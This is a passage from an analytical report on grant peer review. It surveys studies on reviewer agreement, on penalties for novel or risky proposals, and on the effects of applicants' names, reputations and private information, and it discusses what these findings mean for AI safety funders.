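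Other comparisons between fields conflict. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, an Austrian study found reviewers more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. In their own Norwegian data, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, though the gap was only about 13% of the average disagreement. The studies used different measures, which may fully explain the conflict. The Norwegian study measured how far apart the scores for a single application were, whereas reliability also depends on how much applications differ from each other. Reviewers in a field could disagree widely about every proposal and still rank them fairly consistently if the proposals vary enormously.

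So a field's lack of a paradigm is not a good enough reason to assume a lower r, but I would still hesitate to apply the Australian figure to AI safety. Philosophers and historians disagree about plenty, but they have long had degrees, journals and a working idea of competent scholarship. Agencies also try to match each proposal with reviewers who know its subject, so a historian's proposal goes to a historian. A generalist AI safety fund has to decide whether an interpretability project is better than a policy fellowship, which is closer to Alexander's questions than to anything the Australian reviewers faced. Reliability could be ordinary within each line of work but much lower across different lines.

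A funder could measure how far its managers agree by having two of them score the same applications, without conferring, before any decision. Even a small sample would allow a rough estimate. With three scores for each of 72 applications, Erosheva and colleagues could place single-rater reliability between 0.22 and 0.52. The funder could also compare pairs of managers who share an outlook with pairs who don't. If scores correlated at 0.4 in like-minded pairs and 0.2 in mixed pairs, the difference would be a rough estimate of the error that comes from the shared outlook. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance with 72 applications, but would probably be detectable with 300.

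## Experiments on how reviewers treat novel and risky proposals

If every manager at a fund scores unusual proposals one point too low, their average score is too low by the same amount. Adding managers with the same bias won't correct the error, and their agreement will make the low score look more trustworthy. Researchers have looked for such biases with experiments that control what reviewers read.

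The experiments concern novelty, which is how far a proposal departs from existing work, and risk, which is how uncertain it is to succeed. People often confuse the two. A standard experiment may be risky without being novel if its leader has never run a project. A cheap survey on a question nobody has asked is novel but has little risk, because it will almost certainly produce an answer.

### A penalty for the most novel proposals

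For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and by a single author. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished faculty members, some of whom had published on the disease and some of whom had no connection to it, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. These reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

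A librarian tagged each proposal with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a vocabulary of more than 26,000 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if six of those pairs were new, its novelty would be about 9%.

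All else equal, the most novel proposal would be expected to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

The researchers could not assign novelty at random, because it is part of the proposal, so they adjusted for differences in topic, length and the author's publication record. They could do this for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations. At about 14 evaluations per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals, perhaps ten of them in the most novel fifth. A few proposals that were weak for some other reason could have had a large effect on the result. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about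 seven places out of 150, which sounds more modest.

Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators misjudged the most novel ideas because they interpreted them through what they already knew. They couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. If misunderstanding is the cause, talking to applicants should reduce the penalty for novelty. These evaluators couldn't ask applicants questions, while a Coefficient Giving investigator has months to do so. We might therefore expect a smaller penalty at Coefficient than at a fund that mostly works from written applications, but nobody has tested this.

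### Measuring novelty without an agreed vocabulary

It would be hard to repeat this test in AI safety. MeSH terms can measure novelty in medicine because the field has a huge indexed literature and professional librarians who apply the same terms to all of it. AI safety has nothing comparable, and a lot of its work appears in blog posts and forum discussions or stays inside companies. Researchers may have already tried and abandoned a pair of topics that never appears together in the published literature.

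New terminology causes a second problem. Suppose a proposal has 12 terms and one of them was coined last month. All 11 pairs that include that term will be new, so the proposal's novelty will be at least 11 of 66 pairs, or about 17%, even if the term is just a new name for an old idea. A field that is still settling its vocabulary would produce many such false positives. It would also produce false negatives, because a researcher can describe a very different approach in familiar words.

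A funder could ask people to rate novelty instead, but their answers would depend on what they had read. A proposal for a mathematical theory of agents might look routine to a theorist and strange to someone who runs experiments on language models. In a field with several schools of thought, a single number may not capture how novel a proposal is.

It would be easier to measure how far an application departs from what a fund has supported before. That would help the fund check whether it marks down unfamiliar work, though it wouldn't show whether the idea was new to the world.

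### Evaluators who work close to the proposal

The same experiment provides stronger evidence about evaluators' expertise, because the researchers randomly assigned proposals to evaluators. They measured how close an evaluator's work was to a proposal by comparing the MeSH terms in the evaluator's papers with those in the proposal. The closest evaluators gave scores about 0.9 to 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones did, but their scores were no more or less spread out. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists score lower because they can tell when a proposed method won't work, whereas anyone can see why a cure would be valuable.

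This matters more when few people judge each application. With 14 randomly chosen evaluators, every proposal gets a mixture of harsh specialists and more generous outsiders, but an applicant whose only investigator is a specialist starts at a disadvantage. The effect was roughly linear, so evaluators a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the range would differ by about half a point. The ARM Fund's scale is about as wide, and half a point there could decide an application near the threshold.

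However, AI safety evaluators who work close to an applicant's agenda often know the applicant too, and may have staked their own careers on the same approach. There is evidence that closeness can help applicants when reviewers see their names. In a study of NIH by Li, which Boudreau and colleagues discuss, proposals that cited members of the review panel were more likely to win funding. Seeing names may also make the proposal text matter less to reviewers. Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes a Dutch competition in which half the panelists saw applicants' CVs with full proposals and the other half saw the CVs with only a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on the panelists' rankings.

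So specialists at AI safety funds could score proposals more harshly because they see more flaws, or more generously because they like the people and the agenda. Either way, a fund would not know whether the specialists' scores are more accurate. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered an experiment on that question. It randomly assigns reviewers whose expertise matches a proposal closely or loosely, and tests how well each group predicts the proposal's social value.

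### Risky proposals, or just weaker ones

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested how reviewers respond to risk. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to imagine hearing a colleague summarize an NIH application and then to score it. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and one with a randomly chosen weakness in the lead researcher, the planned approach, or both. *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers’ Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, their short account of the experiment, describes these weaknesses as a lead researcher with little experience of running independent research and an approach that lacked pilot studies. All the summaries described the work's innovation and significance in much the same way.

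| Problem in the summary | Reviewers who scored it worse than the flawless one |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced lead researcher | 65% |
| Untested approach | 79% |
| Both | 88% |

Gallo and Schmaling also report odds ratios of about 15, 22 and 36 for a worse overall score. These are harder to interpret than the percentages because they are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 3.4 to 66) and come from a model in which the effect of risk also depends on how a reviewer scored the separate criteria.

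Innovation seemed to stop counting toward the overall score once a proposal had risks. A one-point worse innovation score was associated with 2.24 times the odds of a worse overall score for the flawless proposal, but only 0.85 to 1.23 times the odds for the risky ones, which is close to no relationship. This is only a correlation, because the researchers varied the risks and not the innovation.

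They conclude that risks dominate reviewers' evaluations, and they worry that this holds back ambitious science. But the risky proposals offered no extra reward, so a reviewer who cared only about expected value should also have scored them lower. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reviewers were too cautious. For example, a 60% chance of a result worth 10 has an expected value of 6, while a 40% chance of the same result has an expected value of 4. To detect risk aversion, the experiment would have needed a third option, such as a 40% chance of a result worth 15. That also has an expected value of 6, so a reviewer who ranked it below the first option would be showing a preference for lower risk.

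Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment to test whether other ways of scoring proposals can reveal risk aversion, since an overall score combines risk and return. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that NIH renewed riskier grants less often.

Gallo and Schmaling offer an explanation that probably applies to AI safety. People tend to give more weight to specific information, and their summaries described the risks in detail but said only that the work had "high potential for translational impact". AI safety applications have the same imbalance, perhaps to a greater degree. A manager can see that the founder has never run an organization, but the benefit is a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe, which is much harder to picture.

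But AI safety funders may weigh the two kinds of risk differently. These reviewers penalized an untested approach more than an inexperienced leader. Toner advised worrying less about the idea when the person is strong, so a funder who followed that advice might penalize an inexperienced leader more.

Excessive caution would not be easy to fix by choosing bolder reviewers. Gallo and Schmaling measured participants' openness to experience with a personality questionnaire, as a proxy for risk tolerance, and it did not predict the overall scores they gave. It may have been a poor proxy, since someone who is open to new experiences may still want to see pilot data.

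### What a colleague's score does

In the previous experiments, people scored alone. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) studied how evaluators respond to other people's scores, using two experiments in real competitions at a US medical school. One competition was for computational approaches to health problems and the other for microbiome research, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals in total. Each evaluator scored a proposal, then saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own. The researchers had made up those scores and randomized whether they were high or low.

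Across all the evaluations, compared with seeing scores similar to their own, seeing lower scores led reviewers to cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while seeing higher scores led them to raise theirs by only 0.45. But a reviewer who starts with an 8 on a nine-point scale has much more room to go down than up, and will mostly see lower scores. A fairer comparison uses only reviewers who started near the middle and could have seen either higher or lower scores.

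| Evaluations compared | Change after lower scores | Change after higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle initial scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middle only, adjusted for the initial score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| Middle only, same evaluator on different proposals | −0.91 | +0.51 |

Criticism had the larger effect in every version, but in the second row the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The gap would have only a small effect on a fund's average score. If two managers disagree, and after seeing each other's scores the higher score falls by 0.66 and the lower one rises by 0.50, their average falls by 0.08. The other rows of the table imply a fall of between 0.03 and 0.20, which would mainly affect close decisions.

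Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 40 of these cases, raised them in 14 and left them unchanged in 106. The changes would have replaced 40% of the winners in each competition. The new winners were not necessarily safer projects, because any change in scores can reorder proposals that scored similarly. The researchers did not measure how risky the projects were.

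In the second experiment, evaluators explained in writing why they had or hadn't changed a score. Those who had seen lower scores tended to go back to the proposal and look for weaknesses. Those who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they stood by their judgment or agreed with the others. Seeing a low score seems to make evaluators search for flaws, and they usually find some.

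At the ARM Fund, the other managers read the investigator's assessment before they score, so it could influence their scores in the same way. The influence could be stronger than in the experiment, since the managers know whose opinion they are reading and see the reasons for it. If the reasons are good, the influence could also be more justified, because a real flaw that one manager found should lower everyone's score, whereas the experiment's invented range of numbers contained no information about the proposal.

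Another difference is that the medical evaluators had already committed to a score, whereas an ARM Fund manager may form a first impression while reading a colleague's assessment. If the investigator is enthusiastic, reading the assessment first might make the other managers too generous, an effect the experiment didn't test. Having managers write down a score before reading the assessment, as suggested earlier, would show how much it changes their scores and in which direction.

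### Whether disagreement is a reason to fund

Some people think funders should give extra credit to proposals that divide reviewers, because a radical idea will have both admirers and critics. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would do this. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants and showed each of them four sets of four real project abstracts. Each abstract came with thirty made-up review scores, which varied at random. The researchers ranked the projects by how much they would want to fund them.

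They cared mostly about a project's average score. Raising that average by one standard deviation increased the project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a base of 33%. Raising the variance of its scores, a measure of how much the reviewers disagreed, by one standard deviation increased that chance by 1.8 points. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance.

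Even with this preference, the divisive proposal from the first section of this report, which got ten votes of 1 and ten of 5 from an NIH panel, would lose to the proposal that everyone scored 2. Its average score was a full point worse, and these scientists would treat its variance of 4 as worth only about 0.4 points. They also showed no special preference for projects whose scores fell into two opposing clusters. They seem to have liked moderate disagreement, and only as something close to a tie-breaker. Carson and colleagues estimate that using these preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions.

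Scientists gave more weight to disagreement the closer they worked to a project's subject, and those relatively far from it gave disagreement almost no weight. The closer scientists also tended to prefer the projects, a weak effect but the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found. The tasks differed, though. These scientists ranked abstracts that came with other people's scores, so they had less reason to look for flaws.

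Carson and colleagues also found no sign that low scores carried more weight than high ones. Replacing a middling score with the worst one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. This seems to conflict with Lane and colleagues, but weighing thirty strangers' opinions is different from learning that your own score was too generous.

In a second experiment, 250 other scientists picked four projects out of ten and then learned that their budget had been cut or increased. When they had to drop a project, they tended to drop one with more disagreement than those they kept. When they could add one, they showed no preference for projects with more disagreement. If AI safety grantmakers behave the same way, the rapid growth in their budgets won't by itself lead them to take more risks.

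The scientists were spending hypothetical money, and the experiment measured their preferences, not which projects would have succeeded. Applying the idea to AI safety raises two further problems.

An AI safety fund usually has far too few scores to measure disagreement among reviewers reliably. If reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three scores has a standard error of 100% of the true variance, compared with 26% for thirty. If two managers give a proposal +4 and +1, the gap might reflect a deep split in the field, or it might reflect one manager's tiredness.

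A low score also means something different at the ARM Fund. At NIH, the worst outcome is usually wasted money, but an ARM Fund manager who gives −4 means that the project would do harm. If one manager gives +5 and another gives −4, the fund should find out what harm the second manager expects before treating the disagreement as a sign of originality.

Choosing proposals that divide reviewers may not favor novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores but disagreed about them no more than about the rest. In the experiment on risk, however, scores varied more when the approach was untested or the leader was inexperienced. A fund that rewarded disagreement might therefore support more risky proposals without supporting more novel ones.

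### Why unusual AI safety work might do worse, or better

All four studies drew their participants from biomedicine, and none examined AI safety. Whether AI safety funders penalize novelty is therefore conjecture.

One reason to expect a penalty for novelty is that few people judge each application. In the medical experiment, an unfamiliar idea had about 14 reviewers who might understand it. An applicant to a small fund may have only one, and adding three more won't help much if the fund's managers share assumptions about which approaches are promising. Fear of harm could add to the penalty. Serious harm is easier to rule out when a project resembles many others, so a careful manager might lower an unfamiliar proposal's score without finding anything wrong with it. That caution could be sensible, but the fund would still see fewer new ideas, and it couldn't tell from scores alone whether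 a manager had been cautious or had misunderstood the proposal.

However, many of these funders are trying to find work that others have missed, so their evaluators might count unfamiliarity in a proposal's favor. People who became AI safety grantmakers when the field was obscure may also be more comfortable with strange ideas than the average medical professor.

But neglected work isn't necessarily novel. A fund might fill a gap by paying for a familiar kind of training program in a country that has none. A funder that made an unconventional choice in supporting AI safety can also prefer conventional projects within the field, so its enthusiasm for neglected causes wouldn't show that it treats unfamiliar research agendas well.

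Wider research suggests that the choice of reviewers may matter more than the details of the scoring procedure. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments in working peer review systems and concluded that many interventions changed how people behaved without changing their judgments much. Judgments depended mainly on who the reviewers were and what they knew. He also argues that reviewers in a mature area share training and conventions, but that these reference points weaken near the frontier of knowledge. If so, they may be weaker still in AI safety, where small differences in background could lead two managers to notice different things in the same proposal.

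A group of funders could test for a novelty penalty using Gallo and Schmaling's method. They could write two summaries of the same project, with the same plan, budget and team, one presenting it as an extension of a well-known agenda and the other as a new approach. Each manager would score one version, chosen at random. Because the project would be identical, a consistent difference in scores would come from how new it seemed. One fund with four managers couldn't learn much from this, but several funds together might have enough evaluators to detect a penalty as large as the one in the medical study.

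## Judging applicants by name and reputation

A test like that has to keep the team the same in both versions, because knowing who is behind a project can change its score in two ways. The evaluator may know something true about the applicant's ability, for instance that their last project worked. Status or friendship may also raise the score of a project that is no better than its rivals. Both effects would raise familiar applicants' scores, so a funder can't tell from a higher score alone which effect produced it.

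### Removing names from NIH applications

In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (2021), Nakamura, Mann and colleagues had new reviewers score 1,200 applications that NIH had already reviewed in 2014–2015. Black researchers led 400 of the applications, white researchers whose applications matched those on earlier score, career stage and other characteristics led another 400, and white researchers chosen at random led the rest. A contractor's staff spent 2 to 8 hours removing names and institutions from a copy of each application, plus 2 to 4 hours of checking. Three reviewers then scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy, from 1 (best) to 9.

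| Applicants | Average score with names | Average score without names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, concluded from this that hiding names partly closes the gap between Black and white applicants. The gap did shrink by about half, but only because white applicants' scores got worse. The researchers' preplanned test, on the matched groups, found no significant difference in how redaction affected Black and white applicants (p = 0.17), but a second test, on the random group, did find one.

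The reviewers' impressions of race probably don't explain the change. They guessed that white applicants were white 93% of the time with names and 87% without, yet those applicants still did worse without names. The experiment that varied applicants' apparent race and gender also found little or no bias. But it used made-up names, according to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*. Made-up names have no reputation, so that experiment couldn't have detected an advantage for famous applicants.

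Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse scores. One is a halo effect, in which a good general impression of the applicant or their university inflated the original scores. The other is that redaction removed useful information from the applications. The applicants expected reviewers to see their names, and a leading expert in a technique might have skipped the methodological details because everyone in the field knows they can do it. If so, the penalty would mostly disappear once applicants learned to write for reviewers who can't see who they are. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

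Redaction also didn't always hide the applicant's identity. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or their research group in 22% of reviews of the redacted copies. The rate was 27% for the random white group and 19% for Black applicants. Established researchers are presumably easier to recognize, so hiding names may reduce halo effects least for the applicants who benefit from them most. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* argues that reviewers would still recognize some applicants if NIH redacted every application, because researchers work in such narrow areas that their data, study designs and self-citations identify them.

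I expect redaction to fail more often in AI safety, because the field is much smaller than biomedicine and many applicants have already discussed their ideas with the people who will judge them.

### Scoring the person or the project

Funders can also change how much the applicant counts. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research began replacing its traditional grants with two new programs. In the Project program, ideas and methods made up 75% of the score and the applicants' expertise, experience and resources made up the rest. The first stage of the Foundation program reversed these weights, giving 75% to the lead researcher's leadership, productivity and past contributions and 25% to a one-page summary of the planned research.

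In *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019) compared men's and women's success in 23,918 applications from 2011 to 2016, adjusting for age and area of research.

| Program | Women's chance of success compared with men's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.9 points lower | 2.0 lower to 0.2 higher |
| Project | 0.9 points lower | 3.2 lower to 1.4 higher |
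| Foundation | 4.0 points lower | 6.7 lower to 1.3 lower |

A gap of four percentage points is large, given that only about 16% of applications succeeded overall. It arose in the first stage of the Foundation program, where reviewers mainly judged the applicant. Witteman and colleagues conclude that the gap came from reviewers rating women less favorably as researchers, not from the quality of the women's science.

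That is plausible, but the data aren't enough to confirm it. Applicants had some choice over which program to enter. The researchers also had no data on applicants' publication records, and they acknowledge that differences in those records could explain some or all of the gap, since men publish more on average. Their main test compared each new program with the traditional ones. If I compare the two new programs directly, treating their results as independent, the difference is 3.1 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 6.7, which includes zero.

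The agency then told reviewers to take training on unconscious bias and, as a safeguard, guaranteed that a proportional number of women would reach the second stage. *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (2018), the preprint of the Canadian study, reports that men and women did equally well in the next cycle. We can't tell how much the training contributed.

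Of these agencies' programs, the Foundation program comes closest to Toner's advice to worry less about the idea when the person is strong. The Canadian result suggests a drawback to that advice, because the more a funder relies on its opinion of the person, the more any bias in that opinion affects its grants. At an AI safety funder, the bias might favor people who went through the same training programs as the grantmakers or move in the same social circle. The Canadian data contain no evidence on those two kinds of bias. They also don't show that judging people leads to worse science, because the researchers never compared what the two programs' grantees went on to produce.

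The Hospitalist describes a proposed compromise in which reviewers first judge the research without names, then answer yes or no to whether the investigator has the expertise and resources to do it. This could work for an interpretability experiment, but it makes much less sense for a new organization, where the founder's ability may be most of what the funder is paying for.

### Blinded review at the Gates Foundation

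The Gates Foundation has used anonymous review on a large scale, so a private funder can run it. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied 6,794 proposals that US life scientists sent to the foundation between 2008 and 2017 in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*. Several reviewers scored each proposal independently, without knowing who had written it.

Women still received lower scores. Topic, publication history, earlier applications and the reviewers' own demographics didn't explain the difference, but word choice explained more than half of it. Women used more "narrow" words, which are specific to a topic, and fewer "broad" ones, which reviewers tended to prefer. Once the researchers accounted for wording, the remaining gap was not statistically significant, though a smaller gap with some other cause could still exist.

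Reviewers liked broad words, but proposals full of them led to no more publications or later NIH grants than the others, and perhaps to fewer. Funded women did as well afterwards as funded men, and did better at getting NIH grants.

Hiding applicants' names therefore makes the writing count for more. At an AI safety fund, this could help applicants who know the field's vocabulary and which arguments its grantmakers find persuasive. It might help an outsider with a good idea by removing the comparison with famous names, but it might also hurt them if their proposal doesn't sound like an AI safety proposal.

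### Reviewers who know an applicant's work

The studies so far show that names and reputations affect scores. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, asked whether NIH reviewers who are close to an applicant make better choices. She counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work.

The difficulty is that reviewers may cite people because those people are good. To get around this, Li used the fact that a panel's permanent members have more influence than its temporary ones. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* compares, in its appendix, applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. An applicant cited by two permanent members was about as good, on average, as one cited by two temporary members. If the applicant cited by permanent members still does better, quality is unlikely to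 be the reason.

Li found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. The benefit of the information slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. She concluded that replacing these reviewers with impartial ones could lower the quality of the research NIH supports.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a grantmaker compares an acquaintance with a stranger, and one is better by one standard deviation of merit. The grantmaker's scores have a reliability of 0.2 for strangers, the typical figure from the studies of agreement, and an assumed 0.4 for acquaintances. The table shows the chance that the better applicant gets the higher score, for different sizes of the bonus the grantmaker unconsciously gives the acquaintance.

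| Review | Stranger is better | Acquaintance is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hidden, reliability 0.2 for both | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Names shown, no bonus | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Names shown, bonus of 0.5 standard deviations | 58% | 74% | 66% |
| Names shown, bonus of 1 standard deviation | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Names shown, bonus of 1.5 standard deviations | 42% | 86% | 64% |

The grantmaker can give acquaintances a bonus of one standard deviation and still choose slightly better, on average, than with the names hidden. But a stranger who was better than a competing acquaintance would then win only half the time. A funder that looked only at its average results might not notice how many good strangers it was turning away.

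Lesser-known applicants may also respond over time to being judged by name and reputation. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, Li says that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Some might not apply at all, and the scores would not show that they were missing.

We can't infer from Li's result whether the information would outweigh the bias in AI safety. The information could be more useful there, because NIH applicants usually have publications that any reviewer can look up, whereas an AI safety fund may get an application from someone who has published nothing. A former supervisor or collaborator may then be the only person who can say whether the applicant finishes what they start. The bias could also be worse, because a grantmaker may share a house, an employer or a group of friends with the applicant,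 and these are much stronger ties than having cited someone's papers.

### What private knowledge adds

Zhang has described this private knowledge at the Long-Term Future Fund, where he was a volunteer and occasional contractor. In *Select examples of adverse selection*, he warned new funders that when a fairly well-known project has no money, other grantmakers may already have turned it down for good reasons that they can't share. The projects still looking for money are worse than average because better-informed funders have passed on them, which economists call adverse selection.

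He gives anonymized examples, some altered or merged to protect the people involved. The examples differ in whether the grantmaker had to know who was applying.

Reviewers need to know who applicants are to judge their past performance. Zhang describes an applicant who sounded smart but had produced nothing from an earlier LTFF grant and hadn't explained why. Others had produced results that the fund considered mediocre, which he thinks may be the most common reason for rejection on his list. A blinded reviewer would have seen a promising plan in both cases.

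The fund heard some concerns through other people. Another grantmaker told Zhang about serious problems with a project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could be costly. In another case, a colleague had heard rumors about an applicant. Zhang investigated and found enough to reject the application. He has in mind evidence such as plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts.

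But for one of the applications Zhang rejected, an expert's opinion was more useful than the applicant's name. An academic proposed work in an area that no LTFF manager knew and presented it as a new line of research. Zhang consulted a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who told him it was a common one. The scientist could have told him the same after reading an anonymous copy of the application.

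Reputation could also mislead the fund. One application came with endorsements from community members and used many fashionable terms, but after reading it carefully, the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A reviewer who hadn't seen the endorsements would have had less reason to overrate it.

These cases make it plausible that private knowledge prevents bad grants, but they don't show how often. Zhang chose them partly because they involved possible harm, and he says that most rejections happen because a project doesn't seem worth its cost. He reports following up only one worry. He had noticed some mild warning signs in an applicant's history, but another funder gave the money before he had finished checking. He is now reasonably sure that none of the problems he feared occurred, and he uses the case to show that too much caution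 can do more harm than good.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm bad grants do. A commenter on the post who had made grants through Manifund imagined two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing, so funding them all would gain 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000, three are worth −1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, so funding them all would lose 1,000. The commenter thought the first set was closer to the truth. At that point, the commenter's team had checked with other funders on only 2 of about 20 grants.

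### Passing on a bad reputation

A warning about an applicant is less useful if every funder heard it from the same person. Suppose 30% of projects deserve money, and each funder rejects half of the good projects and 90% of the bad ones. After one rejection, the chance that a project is good falls from 30% to 19%. After three independent rejections, it falls to 7%. But if the second and third funders rejected the project only because they had heard about the first rejection, the chance stays at 19%.

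Funders who share information about applicants in order to be careful can also end up sharing errors. Zhang acknowledges that well-coordinated grantmakers may make the same mistakes, and that independent funders would be less likely to overlook unusual but excellent projects. In the comments, a grantmaker wrote that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information semi-systematically for about a year, though data protection law limited how much they could say. One reader objected that an acquaintance's opinion of someone's work shouldn't spread privately among funders who could each form their own view. The reader was more willing to accept private warnings about people who had repeatedly failed to deliver.

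Favorable opinions spread too. Another LTFF manager spoke to several donors who had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and wanted the projects to get the money sooner. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects. So donors can rely on a fund's reputation without asking what the fund decided.

Applicants have little chance to correct a mistaken story about themselves. Zhang wrote that in most cases like these the fund didn't explain its reasons in such detail, partly because it lacked the staff. Applications also rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's outgoing chair.

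### What conflict rules can and can't catch

Rules on conflicts of interest are supposed to limit favoritism while still letting funders use what their investigators know about applicants. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to list their relationships and financial interests, so a manager can ask harder questions about a grant to an investigator's friend. Disclosure does nothing about a bias that the investigator doesn't recognize.

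A list of relationships would also miss much of what Li measured. Reviewers who had cited an applicant could still take part in the review, because admiring someone's research doesn't count as a conflict of interest. In AI safety, a grantmaker may have spent years arguing for the same approach as an applicant they have never met.

*Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 people involved in French grant review. Their most common suggestion for reducing such conflicts was to hide applicants' names. But one outside reviewer said that knowing the team made it possible to tell whether a well-written project would work, since some teams write good proposals but lack the resources to carry them out.

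A small AI safety fund could have someone who knows the applicant write down specific facts, such as whether the applicant completed their last grant, and have someone who doesn't know the applicant decide how much those facts matter. The first person could still leave facts out, but the second would have more to check in "finished two projects late" than in "very strong candidate".

### Separating information from favoritism

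To learn whether applicants' names help reviewers, a funder would need to compare how well scores given with and without names predict project outcomes. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a working paper on a field study led by the psychologist Tim Pleskac, reports such a comparison for submissions to an academic conference. Every submission got some reviews with the authors' names and some without. The two kinds of review were about equally good at predicting which work would later be published, but they agreed on only 40% of the top submissions. Some of that disagreement is noise, since each kind of review was only moderately reliable.

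So the names seem to have added little useful information there, which favors hiding them. But the reviewers were judging research for presentation at a conference. A funder has to predict whether an applicant will carry out a plan, and the applicant's record should matter more for that.

For an AI safety fund, the comparison could take this form:

S = a + bQ + cK + d(Q × K) + error

S is the evaluator's score, where higher is better. Q is the project's quality relative to the average, as judged later by people who don't know the score. K is 1 if the evaluator knew the applicant and 0 otherwise. If c is positive, acquaintances get higher scores than strangers whose projects were equally good, which suggests favoritism. If d is positive, scores rise more steeply with quality for acquaintances than for strangers, which suggests that the evaluator knows something useful about the acquaintances.

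The fund should also have other managers score the same applications without names, because the acquaintances might differ from the strangers in other ways, such as writing clearer proposals.

To detect the difference in reliability from my earlier example, 0.4 against 0.2, a fund would need about 230 applications from acquaintances and 230 from strangers, even if it could measure quality perfectly. If its measure of quality had a correlation of only 0.5 with true merit, it would need about 1,600 of each. The LTFF's 878 applications in its busy year fall between these totals of 460 and 3,200. A fund also wouldn't normally see how the projects it rejected turned out.

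Zhang's post suggests a partial solution to the last problem, because other funders later paid for many of the projects he describes. A fund could list the applications it rejected over concerns about the person, note which ones found funding elsewhere, and ask someone unaware of the concerns to judge the results a few years later. If those projects did about as well as similar ones that raised no concerns, the private information was of little use. I don't know whether any AI safety funder has done this, or has compared the scores reviewers give with and without applicants' names.

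## Whether review scores predict results, and whether risky work is penalised

A fund can test its review scores by comparing them with how its grants turned out. NIH has the records to do this on a large scale because it has scored applications for decades and requires grantees to acknowledge their grants in published papers. Two teams analyzed the same NIH records and reached very different conclusions.

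### The same data, two conclusions

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) covers 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that built on the work. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the paper with notes for students.

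Better scores could correlate with better results only because panels favor famous researchers, who tend to do well anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted in steps for what a reviewer could have learned from the applicant's CV. The table shows how results differed for grants with a percentile score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

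| Adjusted for | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% fewer | 18.6% fewer |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | 8.8% fewer | 19.6% fewer |
| The above, plus publication history | 7.4% fewer | 15.2% fewer |
| The above, plus career stage, past grants, university, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% fewer | 14.8% fewer |

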